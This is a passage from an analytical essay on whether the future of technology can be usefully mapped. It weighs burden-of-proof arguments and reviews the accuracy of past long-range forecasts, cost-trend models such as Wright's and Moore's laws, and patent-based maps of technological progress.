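The sceptic lacks the exact definitions that an impossibility proof needs. Mathematicians could prove the theorem about the permanent because they had defined exactly what counts as a method. The theorem doesn't settle what ordinary computers can do, because they can do more than add and multiply. That is one reason why the more famous P versus NP question is still open. It is the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Nobody has defined exactly what counts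 as a method for mapping technology, or how good a map must be to count as useful. So even if no useful map can exist, a sceptic might never be able to prove it.

### Possible and worth attempting

Refuting a claim of impossibility can change very little in practice. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new 3-SAT algorithm just tries every possible setting unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits. No computer could hold an input that large, so the algorithm doesn't help anyone who needs to solve 3-SAT today.

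Ćirković's argument has a similar gap. If the sceptic fails to prove that a technology map is impossible, it follows only that the map may be possible. Anyone asking for money to draw one has to say something about its likely cost and use. Ćirković describes the use but says little about the cost or the chance of success.

### Three accounts of the burden

Philosophers and psychologists have proposed different rules for deciding who has to prove what. Douglas Walton, a Canadian philosopher of argumentation, argued that the burden of proof depends on what each person has asserted and what kind of conversation they are having. If one person puts forward a thesis and the other only doubts it, only the first has to prove anything. If both put forward a thesis, each must support their own. Once one side has given a reasonable argument, the burden can move to the other side to answer it.

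By this standard, the burden of proof fell first on Ćirković, who asserted that technology "must always be mappable" and proposed a research programme. His arguments from the car mechanic and the record of exploratory engineering are reasonable, so a critic now has to answer them. A critic can do that by replying that the car already exists and future technologies do not, without proving anything impossible. The critic in Ćirković's paper goes further and claims that "we can never hope to map" the space. Ćirković is right that this critic has to support that claim, but wrong to ask the same of a critic who makes only the more cautious reply.

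Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford, two psychologists who study reasoning, think that burdens of proof matter much less outside the courtroom. A court needs a threshold of proof because it has to reach a verdict. People who are only discussing whether something is true may never need to decide who has won. They can adjust their confidence instead, and what matters is how much each piece of evidence should change it.

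Suppose someone starts out 30 per cent confident that a useful map is possible. She then learns that nobody has proved it impossible. If the map is possible, there is certain to be no such proof. If it is impossible, there would probably still be no proof, say with a 95 per cent chance, because such proofs are so hard to find. Her new confidence should be

0.30 × 1 / (0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 0.95) = 0.31

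The sceptic's failure to produce a proof has changed her confidence that a map is possible by one percentage point. The critic's evidence, that nobody has produced a map, is about as weak. If hardly anyone has tried, there was perhaps a 90 per cent chance of having no map by now even if one is possible, and her confidence falls from 30 to 28 per cent. If many well-funded teams had tried and failed, that chance might have been only 20 per cent, and her confidence would fall to 8 per cent. On this account, both sides would learn more from a serious attempt to produce a map than from arguing about who bears the burden of proof.

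A threshold of proof matters once somebody has to act, and it should then depend on how bad it would be to be wrong. Criminal courts demand strong proof because convicting an innocent person is a grave harm. Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, has asked where the burden should fall for forecasts of AI that would transform the world. Surveying every pair of technology domains would take 770 years of work, which would cost roughly 115 million dollars at 150,000 dollars a year. If the disaster to be avoided would cost 10 trillion dollars, the survey would pay for itself if it cut the chance of that disaster by one in 87,000, so Ćirković would not need to show that the map is likely to succeed. The survey also compares well with the universal surveillance that Bostrom sketches, which would cost far more and threaten everyone's freedom.

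By the same figures, a survey that raised the chance of the disaster by one in 87,000, perhaps by leading someone to one of Nielsen's recipes for ruin, would do more than 100 million dollars of expected damage. So Ćirković needs less evidence to argue that a map might work than to argue that looking is safe. A critic who wants to prevent even a small trial would have to show that it is nearly hopeless or that it is dangerous. A government would need much better evidence to drop a precaution because a map showed no danger than to add one because a map showed some.

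### Preparing without predicting

In *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, the Darmstadt philosopher Alfred Nordmann rejects the assumption, shared by both sides, that preparing for future technology requires some knowledge of it. He describes physics students who had to run across a basketball court and drop a ball so that it hit a marked spot. Many let go directly above the spot and missed, although they knew the law of inertia. Basketball players manage without knowing the law. Firefighters train for an aircraft crashing into a nuclear power station, and student drivers learn to expect a child running after a ball. Both are preparing for things that can happen in the world as it is, because versions of them have happened before, and neither is predicting the future.

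He contrasts this with attempts to foresee a world that new technology has transformed. Anticipating the loss of privacy from mind-reading machines, for instance, would require knowing about breakthroughs nobody has made and how society will have changed by then. The people of that world will have different values, and he thinks it paternalistic to judge their technologies for them. Looking too far ahead can also make people overlook developments closer at hand. Fracking was an old idea, but it surprised policymakers who expected the latest science to determine the future of energy.

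Nordmann wants people to keep imagining other worlds, but to treat them as thought experiments and ask whether they would like to live there, not whether such a world is coming. The political scientist David Guston worries that an "ethical ostrich" who ignores the future may help to perpetuate present injustices. Nordmann (2008), in *No Future for Nanotechnology?*, also describes a view nearly opposite to his own. The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy wants an image of the future "sufficiently catastrophic to be repulsive" and believable enough to make people prevent it, and a map of black balls could provide one.

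The line between the present world and the future one is harder to draw than Nordmann suggests. He lists solar-powered aeroplanes among the things that exist only as hopes and promises, but a piloted one crossed the English Channel in 1981. Much exploratory engineering also falls on the present side of the line, since it starts from known physics.

His advice works best for accidents that resemble earlier ones and leave survivors to learn from them. Nobody could learn from a technology that destroyed civilisation the first time anyone used it. General readiness, such as spare capacity and institutions that react quickly, would help against many surprises, including some that no mapper would think of. But people sometimes need to know what kind of danger they are preparing for. A fire brigade can train without knowing which building will burn, but it needs to know beforehand if the building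 is full of magnesium, because water makes a magnesium fire worse.

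## How well experts have foreseen technology decades ahead

Any technology map would depend on people's judgement about machines that nobody has built. Many published forecasts of this kind are now old enough to check, and their scores range from 3 to 100 per cent correct. Some forecasters were better than others, but much of the difference comes from what they tried to forecast and how strictly assessors marked the results.

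### Why old forecasts are hard to mark

In 2019 Luke Muehlhauser reviewed past forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead, and concluded that it was hard to learn much from them. He did the review for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that uses such long-range forecasts when deciding on grants.

Many of the forecasts are too vague to check. Forecasters in 1964 expected "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate they had to be to count as reliable. Even a precise forecast can be hard to check. One forecast from 1967 was that about 232 million Americans would be aged 14 or over in 2000, but the two sources that could be used to check it conflict, and one of them covers only people aged 15 or over.

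Forecasters also seldom said how confident they were. Someone who is right half the time has done well if they claimed to be 50 per cent sure, but badly if they claimed to be 90 per cent sure. There is usually no baseline, such as a poll of educated people from the same year, to show how hard the questions were. Anyone can get a perfect score with easy predictions, such as that the world will still have more than five billion people in ten years. Muehlhauser adds that the forecasters often had little reason to try hard, since nobody planned to check their answers.

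Open Philanthropy paid for a new study of old long-range forecasts, but Muehlhauser warned readers not to draw major conclusions from it either. The study treated every forecast as a claim about roughly when something would first happen, so a 1975 forecast that engineers would do something by 2000 could be counted as wrong because they had already done it in 1985.

### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

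One of the best-known long-range forecasts is *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Anthony Wiener and Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurist. It lists 100 innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright asked eight scientific and industrial experts to rate each one on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?". About 45 of the 100 forecasts had an average rating of at least "Okay" and so counted as right.

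The judges' favourites included business use of computers and satellite broadcasts direct to homes. The forecasts they rated worst included human hibernation, cheap missile defence and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. They gave their highest rating to cheap worldwide communication, "perhaps using satellites, lasers, and light pipes" (optical fibres). Kahn and Wiener had therefore put the laser and the optical fibre together about three years before anyone made glass clear enough for long-distance calls, although Rosenberg uses this pair to show how hard it is to foresee an invention's uses. Their forecast resembles an entry on a coarse map, since it specifies what the technology will do and only suggests how.

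Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, accepts Albright's grading of the forecasts and asks how confident Kahn and Wiener were in them. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the forecasts. They also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, which they called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. The top of that range, five to one in favour, is a probability of 83 per cent, so they must have thought each item on the main list at least that likely. They should therefore have expected at least 83 of the 100 forecasts to succeed, but only 45 did. Muehlhauser concedes that the book is ambiguous about whether it makes predictions at all, but thinks Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident.

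### Three in four, or one in seven?

Kott and Perconti (2018), both scientists at the US Army Research Laboratory, report a much better record in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They collected 81 forecasts made in the 1990s, nearly all for 2020. The forecasts came from sources including a magazine article, a think-tank report and an adventure novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists scored the forecasts from 0 to 1, each rating only those in subjects they knew. A technology received a 1 if anyone in any country had tested a finished system, put one on sale or fielded one, even as an experiment. The average score was 0.76.

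Forecasts about handling information, such as sensors and cyber warfare, averaged 0.87, while those about physical things, such as guns, armour and vehicles, averaged 0.65. Albright had found a similar gap in *The Year 2000*, where about 80 per cent of the forecasts about computers and communications were right, compared with less than half in other fields. He suggested that in 1967 computers were already improving and getting cheaper along steady trends that forecasters could extend.

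Some of the choices behind the 0.76 were generous. Kott and Perconti left out vague forecasts and asked only whether a technology existed, not whether it was widely used. The judges also worked for an army that funds much of this research and can thereby help its own forecasts come true. But Kott and Perconti also deleted the forecasters' caveats and published two years before the deadline, which may have lowered the score. They also offer a figure of 89 per cent, which counts every forecast that pointed to a promising and still active line of research, even if the weapon never leaves the laboratory. In *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025), Kott and Perconti gave NATO's defence college the figure of "76% or better", apparently based on the same 81 forecasts.

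Fye and colleagues reported a far lower accuracy rate in 2013. They drew on a project for the US Department of Defense, described in New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and could check 1,055. According to Kott and Perconti, forecasts up to ten years ahead were right 38 or 39 per cent of the time, and those for 11 years or more only 14 per cent.

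The two results conflict less than they seem to. Kott and Perconti's 76 per cent mostly reflects whether a technology had arrived by the predicted year. Fye and colleagues' 14 per cent includes only forecasts whose event happened close to the predicted year, within 30 per cent of the forecast period on either side. For example, a forecast made in 1995 of armed drones in 2020 covers 25 years, so Fye and colleagues would have required the drones to arrive between mid-2012 and mid-2027. The United States was already firing missiles from drones in 2001, so they would have marked the forecast wrong, while Kott and Perconti's judges would have marked it right.

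Fye and colleagues found that expert opinion produced the most forecasts of things that eventually happened, but extending numerical trends gave more accurate dates. Six of the eight forecasting methods beat a random guess, though Muehlhauser does not find that comparison convincing.

Other long-range studies are small or were done by the forecasters themselves. In 1981 a panel predicted that, over the next 30 years, nine possible developments in mental health care would happen and nine others would not. Thirteen of the 18 predictions (72 per cent) were right. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about one time in 20. The TechCast project, which forecasts when technologies will reach 30 per cent adoption in industrial countries, reports typical errors of one to three years on forecasts ten years ahead. These errors are much smaller than those Fye and colleagues found, but the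 checking apparently relied on expert opinion too.

### Bombs and borders

The political psychologist Philip Tetlock is known for showing that experts often do little better than informed outsiders at predicting politics a few years ahead. He also asked experts for forecasts up to 25 years ahead, the last of which came due in 2022. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) reports the results. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the chance that each of about 20 countries would test a nuclear weapon and declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the chance that various borders would change.

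These forecasters gave probabilities, so Tetlock and colleagues could use the Brier score:

(f − x)²

Here f is the probability the forecaster gave, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50 per cent gets 0.25. The study also has the baselines that Muehlhauser missed elsewhere. One is to predict that nothing will ever change. The other is to give every country the true overall rate of change, which nobody could have known in advance. The average scores for the 25-year forecasts were:

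| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting no change | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Predicting the true overall rate | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Non-experts | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Experts | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The experts did clearly better on nuclear weapons but had no advantage on borders. They gave an average probability of 72 per cent to the countries that declared themselves nuclear powers within 25 years and 9 per cent to those that did not, although they spent only about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their study, including "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". Only three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea, changed their nuclear status, so the nuclear result depends heavily on a few cases.

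The experts were predicting who would adopt a dangerous technology, not its invention, since the atomic bomb was already more than 40 years old in 1988. Anyone mapping dangers would also have to predict adoption. The experts' success suggests that some political questions are predictable decades ahead, if the answers change slowly and depend partly on facilities such as reactors and enrichment plants.

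The study also illustrates why anyone looking for black balls has little reason to rely on a forecaster's good record from a period without catastrophes, which is weak evidence that the forecaster would see one coming. In 1997 the proliferation experts put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years at 5 per cent, and the others put it at 13 per cent. Nobody used one, so the experts scored better, but they would have scored worse if somebody had.

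### Luu and Karnofsky

Dan Luu, an engineer who has worked at Google, judged futurists more harshly. In *Futurist predictions*, Luu (2022) started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, so as not to choose people by their results. Most had made predictions that were too vague or too far ahead to score. Of the three he scored properly, Patrick Dixon got 10 per cent, Ray Kurzweil 7 per cent and Michio Kaku 3 per cent. For contrast, Luu added some people he remembered as good forecasters. The programmer Steve Yegge got about half of his predictions right, mostly for the next five to ten years. The economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his bets, mainly by betting against other people's wild claims. Luu's explanation is that good forecasters know a subject deeply and study their own mistakes, while the futurists had a "cocktail party" understanding and applied one or two big ideas to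 everything.

Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, reached the verdict in his title. He had asked a research group called Arb to mark the non-fiction predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they are famous for their stories rather than for being right. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction and separated predictions about what technology would be able to do from predictions about how it would affect the economy or culture. These are the results for predictions at least 30 years ahead, leaving out ambiguous cases and near misses:

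| | What technology can do | Effects on economy or culture | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) | 23 of 52 (44%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) | 129 of 277 (47%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) | 19 of 60 (32%) |
| Together | 110 of 216 (51%) | 61 of 173 (35%) | 171 of 389 (44%) |

Counting near misses as wrong, as Luu thinks they should be, explains only a small part of the gap between 44 per cent and 7. Even if every ambiguous case is also counted as wrong, Asimov gets 35 per cent, Clarke 40 and Heinlein 28. Luu also refuses to mark statements that something "may well" happen, since they can't turn out false, and he found some that Arb had marked right. Arb also made the opposite mistake of marking a correct prediction wrong, as a commenter on Karnofsky's essay pointed out. Heinlein wrote in 1949 that space travel would come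 in much less than fifty years, and Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth 12 years later.

Luu accepts that the three novelists did significantly better than the futurists he graded, even under stricter grading. So the two men disagree partly because they graded different people's predictions.

They do overlap on Kurzweil, whose score varies widely depending on who marks his predictions. A business associate credits him with 86 per cent. Luu marked the list behind that claim and found 4 of its 59 predictions right. Stuart Armstrong, co-author of the paper on intergalactic probes, had volunteers mark Kurzweil's 1999 predictions about 2009, and in *Assessing Kurzweil* described him as an acceptable forecaster "with very poor self-assessment". A later round covered 105 predictions about 2019. Karnofsky rates Kurzweil's record over the two rounds as somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine". Luu averaged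 the volunteers' marks for each prediction in the later round and found that only 3 of the 105 were true and 32 were false. The other 70 fell in between, so a generous reader and a harsh one could score him very differently.

The two also wanted the scores for different purposes. Karnofsky was answering people who dismiss all long-range forecasting, including his own forecasts about AI, so he only needed to show that it isn't hopeless. Luu wanted to know whose methods deserve trust. A forecaster who is right about surprising things 45 per cent of the time is well worth hearing, but a government should not base a policy on any one of his predictions.

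How surprising the predictions were therefore matters a great deal. Luu says that Kurzweil's few successes were mostly safe predictions, such as the continued spread of cochlear implants. Arb rated the difficulty of each prediction by how far it departed from what people expected at the time. Asimov got 10 of 21 difficult predictions right, Clarke 14 of 24 and Heinlein 1 of 17. The raters knew how things had turned out, which may have affected their difficulty ratings. Even so, Asimov and Clarke evidently did not get their scores by predicting the obvious, and Karnofsky has the stronger argument on this point.

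### Whether, when and with what effect

The studies broadly agree that experts predict what people will be able to build better than they predict when people will build it or what it will change. Arb's three writers were right about half the time on capabilities and a third of the time on effects. When Fye and colleagues' forecasters predicted dates more than ten years ahead, they were right only one time in seven. *Futurism's Track Record*, a post on a discussion site based on wide reading, similarly describes futurists as fairly accurate about what is feasible, too optimistic about dates, and poor at foreseeing social consequences or which working inventions would sell.

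The scores probably understate how well people judge possibility. On Albright's scale, forecasts that might still come true were rated "Not Yet" and counted as failures. If a machine forecast for 2000 arrives in 2030, the forecaster was still right that it was possible. But a claim of possibility without a date can hardly ever be proved wrong, so nobody can score it fairly.

None of these studies scored claims about which technologies depend on which others, the main content of a tech tree. Gerard O'Neill, a physicist and futurist whose book *2081* appeared around 1980, did reason about such dependencies. He argued that people could safely have predicted the car before anyone invented the petrol engine, because steam could have powered it. This is a sound argument about an "or" in the tech tree, and it resembles Gwern's. Yet O'Neill also expected many space colonies by about 2010. He may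 have been right that several designs would work, but nobody was willing to pay for one.

### Why the forecasts failed

If the complexity critique is right, many forecasts should have failed because some other technology got in the way. Nobody in these studies counted failures by cause. But Muehlhauser, Luu, Karnofsky and a commenter on *Futurism's Track Record* describe some failures clearly enough to sort. Here are 14 of them by their main cause, as far as one can tell:

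| Main cause | Failed forecasts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Cost, demand or politics | Mining with nuclear explosives; cheap missile defence; hovering vehicles; 3-D television in transparent cubes; robots all over Mars by 1983; space colonies by 2010; ocean colonies by 2000 | 7 |
| Science or engineering that did not arrive | Human hibernation; unlimited lifespans by 2011; a replacement for the microprocessor by 2020 | 3 |
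| Another technology | Many phone lines in each home by 2005; phone calls too cheap to record; metals from seawater using fusion power; airships capturing cities | 4 |

The first two forecasts in the last row are Dixon's. He correctly expected phone lines to get cheaper and concluded that each household would have many of them. Families bought mobile phones and broadband instead. He also thought calls would become so cheap that phone companies could not afford to track each one, although he expected computer storage to get much cheaper too. Clarke's seawater factories needed cheap fusion power, which nobody has yet supplied. Airships flew, but aeroplanes proved safer and more useful.

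Four of the 14 cases give the critique some support, but cost, demand and politics account for more of them. The sample is small, the writers picked these cases because they were interesting, and several could go in another row of the table. A coarse map could also have prevented Dixon's mistakes, because he knew about both technologies in each pair but failed to put them together. Fye and colleagues have better statistics on a related question. They coded each forecast for the complexity of the technology and found that complexity made no significant difference to accuracy. That counts mildly against the critique, although a complex machine is different from a complex web of technologies.

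However, all this evidence covers only technologies that somebody forecast, while the critic's main worry is about the ones that nobody did. Kott and Perconti call this perhaps the most profound limitation of their study. They say that failing to foresee a technology is just as serious as wrongly predicting one, though for someone looking for black balls it is much worse.

We can't tell from examples how often forecasters miss new technologies. Another commenter on *Futurism's Track Record* lists home computers, the web and antibiotics among those they failed to foresee. Someone replies that Murray Leinster described networked home computers in a 1946 short story. But magazines printed so many stories about future technology that a reader could probably find one to match almost any invention, and nobody in 1946 could have known which story to believe.

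To measure how many important technologies forecasters missed, researchers could ask experts to list the 50 military technologies that mattered most in 2020, without showing them the old forecasts. They could then look for each technology in the books and reports of the 1990s. If only 20 of the 50 appeared, the forecasters would have missed 60 per cent of the list, even if three-quarters of their predictions had come true.

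## What partial maps of technology have achieved

Fye and colleagues found that people who extended numerical trends predicted the timing of new technologies more accurately than experts did. Other researchers have taken that approach much further, using decades of prices, patents and research papers to test how well earlier records would have predicted later ones. Each project covers only part of the technology space, but the results help test the complexity critique. If interactions between technologies prevent accurate prediction, forecasts that ignore those interactions should do badly.

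### How errors grow with time

Moore's law, the best-known trend in technology, is Gordon Moore's prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Many other technologies follow a looser version, in which the cost falls by roughly the same percentage each year, but that percentage varies enormously between technologies. The cost of a watt of solar capacity fell from about $1,910 in 1956 to 82 cents in 2013 (in 2013 dollars), while coal costs about what it did in 1890.

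Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, asked how far anyone should trust such trends. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, which means that each year it moves by a steady amount plus a random shock:

y_t = y_{t−1} + μ + n_t

Here y_t is the natural logarithm of the cost in year t. The drift, μ, is the average yearly change in y_t, and it is negative for a technology whose cost is falling. The shock, n_t, has variance K². Shocks accumulate because each year's change starts from the previous year's cost.

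To forecast the cost τ years ahead, a forecaster averages the last m yearly changes to estimate the drift, then extends the latest cost at that rate. Two things can go wrong:

1. Shocks will keep coming. There will be τ of them, each with variance K², so they add τK² to the variance of the error.
2. The estimate of the drift may be off. An average of m changes has variance K²/m. The forecaster multiplies the estimate by τ, which multiplies its variance by τ², so this adds K²τ²/m.

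Past shocks are independent of future ones in this model, so the two variances simply add up:

variance of the error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

With data on ten past changes (m = 10), the error grows as follows. The variances are in multiples of K², and the typical error is the square root of the total variance.

| Years ahead | From future shocks | From misjudging the drift | Total | Typical error, compared with one year ahead |
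|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 7.4 |

For solar modules, Farmer and Lafond estimate a drift of −0.10 and a K of 0.15. At that rate, the price should fall to about 14 per cent of its starting level in 20 years. The typical error is a factor of 3.2 in either direction, so the price could easily be anywhere between 4 and 43 per cent of that level. The forecaster can be fairly sure that solar modules will get cheaper, but not by how much. With a longer record of 33 past changes instead of ten, the typical error at 20 years is about a quarter smaller.

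### Six thousand forecasts of the past

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by making forecasts from various dates in the past. Each time they used only six years of costs, forecast up to 20 years ahead, and compared the result with what had happened. This gave them 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, from milk to DNA sequencing. The errors grew with time much as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice the predicted size. This seems to be because shocks persist, so one unusually good year tends to follow another. After the researchers corrected for this, the predicted errors matched the real ones well at almost every horizon. With the correction, the 20-year error in the example above is about ten times the one-year error instead of seven.

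Farmer and Lafond's forecasts are awkward for the complexity critique. The price of a solar module depends on silicon, glass, factory equipment, interest rates and subsidies, and they modelled none of these. Trends sometimes broke, but not often or badly enough to make the forecasts useless. Perhaps the many influences on a price partly cancel out, as the movements of air molecules do in a tyre.

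The sample makes the method look better than it is, however. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, including nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. A forecaster at the time could not have known which technologies these would be. About three-quarters of the remaining 53 are chemicals or metals, and the sample excludes inventions that failed too early to leave a record of their cost.

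The method can also compare two technologies, which a tech tree without dates cannot do. Farmer and Lafond imagine a rival to solar modules that costs a third as much but is not getting any cheaper. Solar has an even chance of being cheaper than the rival after about 11 years, and still only about a 78 per cent chance after 20. The same calculation could be used to estimate whether a protective technology will become affordable before a dangerous one, though the answer would probably be just as uncertain.

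### Learning by making

An older rule relates cost to production instead of time. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright observed that the cost of making an aeroplane fell by a constant fraction each time the total number built doubled. Economists call this an experience curve, or Wright's law. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six such rules on 62 technologies and found that Wright's gave the best forecasts. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) later found that Wright's law and Moore's law performed about equally well on 51 products.

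The two rules usually agree because production tends to grow exponentially. Suppose each doubling of total production cuts the cost by 20 per cent, and total production grows by 25 per cent a year. Total production then doubles about every 3.1 years and the cost falls by about 7 per cent a year, so a forecast based only on the passage of time would give the same answer.

The difference matters to anyone who wants to change the order in which technologies arrive. If producing a technology lowers its cost, a government can bring it forward by buying a lot of it early, as Drago says governments did with renewable energy. But lower costs may also increase production, since people buy more of something when it gets cheaper. Lafond and colleagues also gave their forecasts an advantage by assuming that future production was already known. Real forecasters have to predict it, which is hard. Jakhmola,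 Jewell and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth*, find that countries build wind and solar power at a fairly steady pace for long periods, interrupted by sudden pulses of growth.

Experience curves can supply some of what the rocket equation left out, including cost. *From Sputnik to Starship* fits one to space launches and puts the average cost of getting a kilogram into orbit at roughly $3,800 today and about $300 in 2040, if the mass launched keeps growing by 13.3 per cent a year. The curve became steeper around 2010, so a forecast fitted in 2009 would have underestimated later progress.

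Forecasters of a young technology have to guess even which curve to use. *The structure of technological learning* examines electrolysers, which use electricity to make hydrogen. One modeller may assume that experience in any factory lowers costs in all of them, and another that it lowers costs only within the same region or for the same design. Both assumptions are defensible, and they can produce very different cost forecasts even at the same rate of learning.

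### Trends against experts

Solar power offers an unusually good opportunity to compare forecasting methods. Much climate policy relies on integrated assessment models, which simulate the economy and the energy system together. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2021) examined 2,905 projections from these models for the cost of solar power systems between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6 per cent a year, and all were below 6 per cent. The cost actually fell by 15 per cent a year, or about 80 per cent over the decade, compared with the 23 per cent implied by the average projection.

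Way and colleagues blame some of the modellers' assumptions, such as limits on how fast solar power could grow and a "floor" below which its cost could not fall. Real costs repeatedly fell below such floors. The models represent far more interactions than Farmer and Lafond's one-line equation does, yet simple extrapolation did much better. Trying to map every interaction may therefore work less well than leaving most of them out, if the extra detail introduces bad guesses.

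Experts did not do well either. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared forecasts of what six energy technologies would cost in 2019 with the actual costs. Some forecasts came from surveys of experts and others from Moore's or Wright's law. CMCC, a climate research institute that helped with the study, summarised the results in *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*. According to that summary, the trend-based forecasts came closer for five of the six technologies. Their ranges, which were meant to have a 90 per cent chance of including the true cost, also included it much more often than the experts' ranges did. The comparison is small, covering ten years at most and technologies whose costs tend to move together.

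Both methods predicted slower progress than occurred in five of the six cases. Meng and colleagues think this was probably because policy and markets changed the whole energy sector at once. Their explanation gives the critic some support, since extrapolating a trend can't predict a change in the forces behind it. The futurists usually made the opposite mistake and expected things too soon. Forecasters also can't correct for expert pessimism by making every forecast a little more optimistic, because for several decades experts expected nuclear power in the United States to cost about a third of what it did.

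Forecasts for renewables have remained pessimistic since these studies. Vatankhah Ghadim, Haas and colleagues reviewed 40 studies with more than 150 scenarios in *Are we too pessimistic?* (2025). The newer projections are better than the old ones, but most of their projected costs for 2050 are close to current costs. The projected investment cost for large solar plants in the United States in 2050 is 30 per cent higher than the current one.

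Experts may help produce better cost forecasts if they are asked about a technology's design instead of its cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method that Sievert and colleagues tried in 2024. They asked experts how complex a technology's design is and how much each installation has to be customised, then looked up how fast technologies of that kind have usually improved. For solar power, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the resulting cost ranges overlapped with the actual costs by 83 to 100 per cent. Wide ranges overlap easily, and Sievert and colleagues already knew the actual costs. But the method is promising for mapping future technologies, because an engineer can judge how complex a design is before anyone has sold the technology.

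### A map made from patents

Cost records exist for only a few dozen technologies, but Singh, Triulzi and Magee wanted improvement rates for every technology. In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, they identified 1,757 domains, the number used earlier to calculate the possible pairs. A domain is a set of inventions that do the same job using the same body of knowledge. Patent examiners used to file each US patent under both an American and an international classification system. To find the domains, Singh and his co-authors took every overlap between a class in one system and a class in the other, and kept those with enough patents to analyse.

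Singh and his co-authors could not measure how fast each domain was improving, so they estimated it. Researchers had already measured the improvement rates of 30 technologies over decades. Among them, the best predictor of a technology's rate was how central its patents were in the network of patent citations. Singh and his co-authors assumed that the same relationship held in every domain. Their slowest domain is mechanical skin treatment for hair and wrinkles, at 1.9 per cent a year, a rate at which performance would double in about 37 years. Their fastest is the management of computer networks, at 228.8 per cent a year, where performance would double in well under a year.

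This is the nearest thing to a complete coarse map of existing technology, and anyone can search it online by keyword. But most of it remains unchecked, since the technologies with measured rates account for less than 15 per cent of US patents. The fastest domains are mostly software, where people have rarely measured performance over long periods, so the highest estimates are among the hardest to verify.

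### Do the links between technologies help?

Singh and his co-authors give each domain its own rate, but the complexity critique concerns interactions between domains. *Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics* (Pichler, Lafond and Farmer, 2020) tested these interactions with patents, using a model in which the pace of invention in one domain depends on the pace in the domains it relies on. Suppose battery patents have been growing by 5 per cent a year, and invention suddenly speeds up in the branches of chemistry they draw on. A forecaster who looked only at batteries would expect another 5 per cent, while one who also looked at the chemistry would expect more. Pichler and colleagues found that knowing the pace in related domains improves predictions.

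They also cite earlier work on groups of patent classes in which progress in each class helps the others. These groups have grown over time, and the classes inside them produce more inventions than those outside. This is some evidence for the feedback in the TAP equation.

*A new mapping of technological interdependence* (Fronzetti Colladon, Guardabascio and Venturini, 2023) uses the text of 6.5 million US patents granted between 1976 and 2021. It separates the effect of how inventive a sector's neighbours are from the effect of how the sector is connected to them. In the long run the two matter about equally. A burst of invention in neighbouring sectors has an effect fairly quickly, while the effect of stronger connections takes longer to appear but lasts longer.

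Interactions between technologies are therefore partly regular, and a forecaster who knows about them can do better than one who ignores them. The critic is wrong to treat them only as an obstacle. But these studies predict only how much people will invent in each field. The number of patents can match the forecast even if nobody foresaw what was in them, and someone looking for black balls would need to know what was in them.

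### Predicting which ideas will meet

Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues (2022) tried to get closer to predicting the content of future research. In *Predicting the Future of AI with AI*, they built a network from more than 100,000 papers on artificial intelligence. Each of its roughly 64,000 points is a concept, and a line joins two concepts if they appear in the same paper. They then set a public challenge, described in *A Method to Predict Semantic Relations on Artificial Intelligence Papers* (2022), in which entrants used the network as it stood in 2017 to estimate which unconnected concepts would appear together in a paper by 2020.

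That many concepts form about two billion pairs. An analyst who spent an hour on each would need a million years, but a computer can score them all, so the number of pairs is a weaker objection to mapping than it was when people had to examine each one. The most successful entries used hand-picked features that seemed likely to matter, rather than simply giving the whole network to a learning algorithm. An obvious feature is the number of neighbours two concepts share, because concepts with many shared neighbours are likely to become linked, just as two people with many friends in common are likely to meet.

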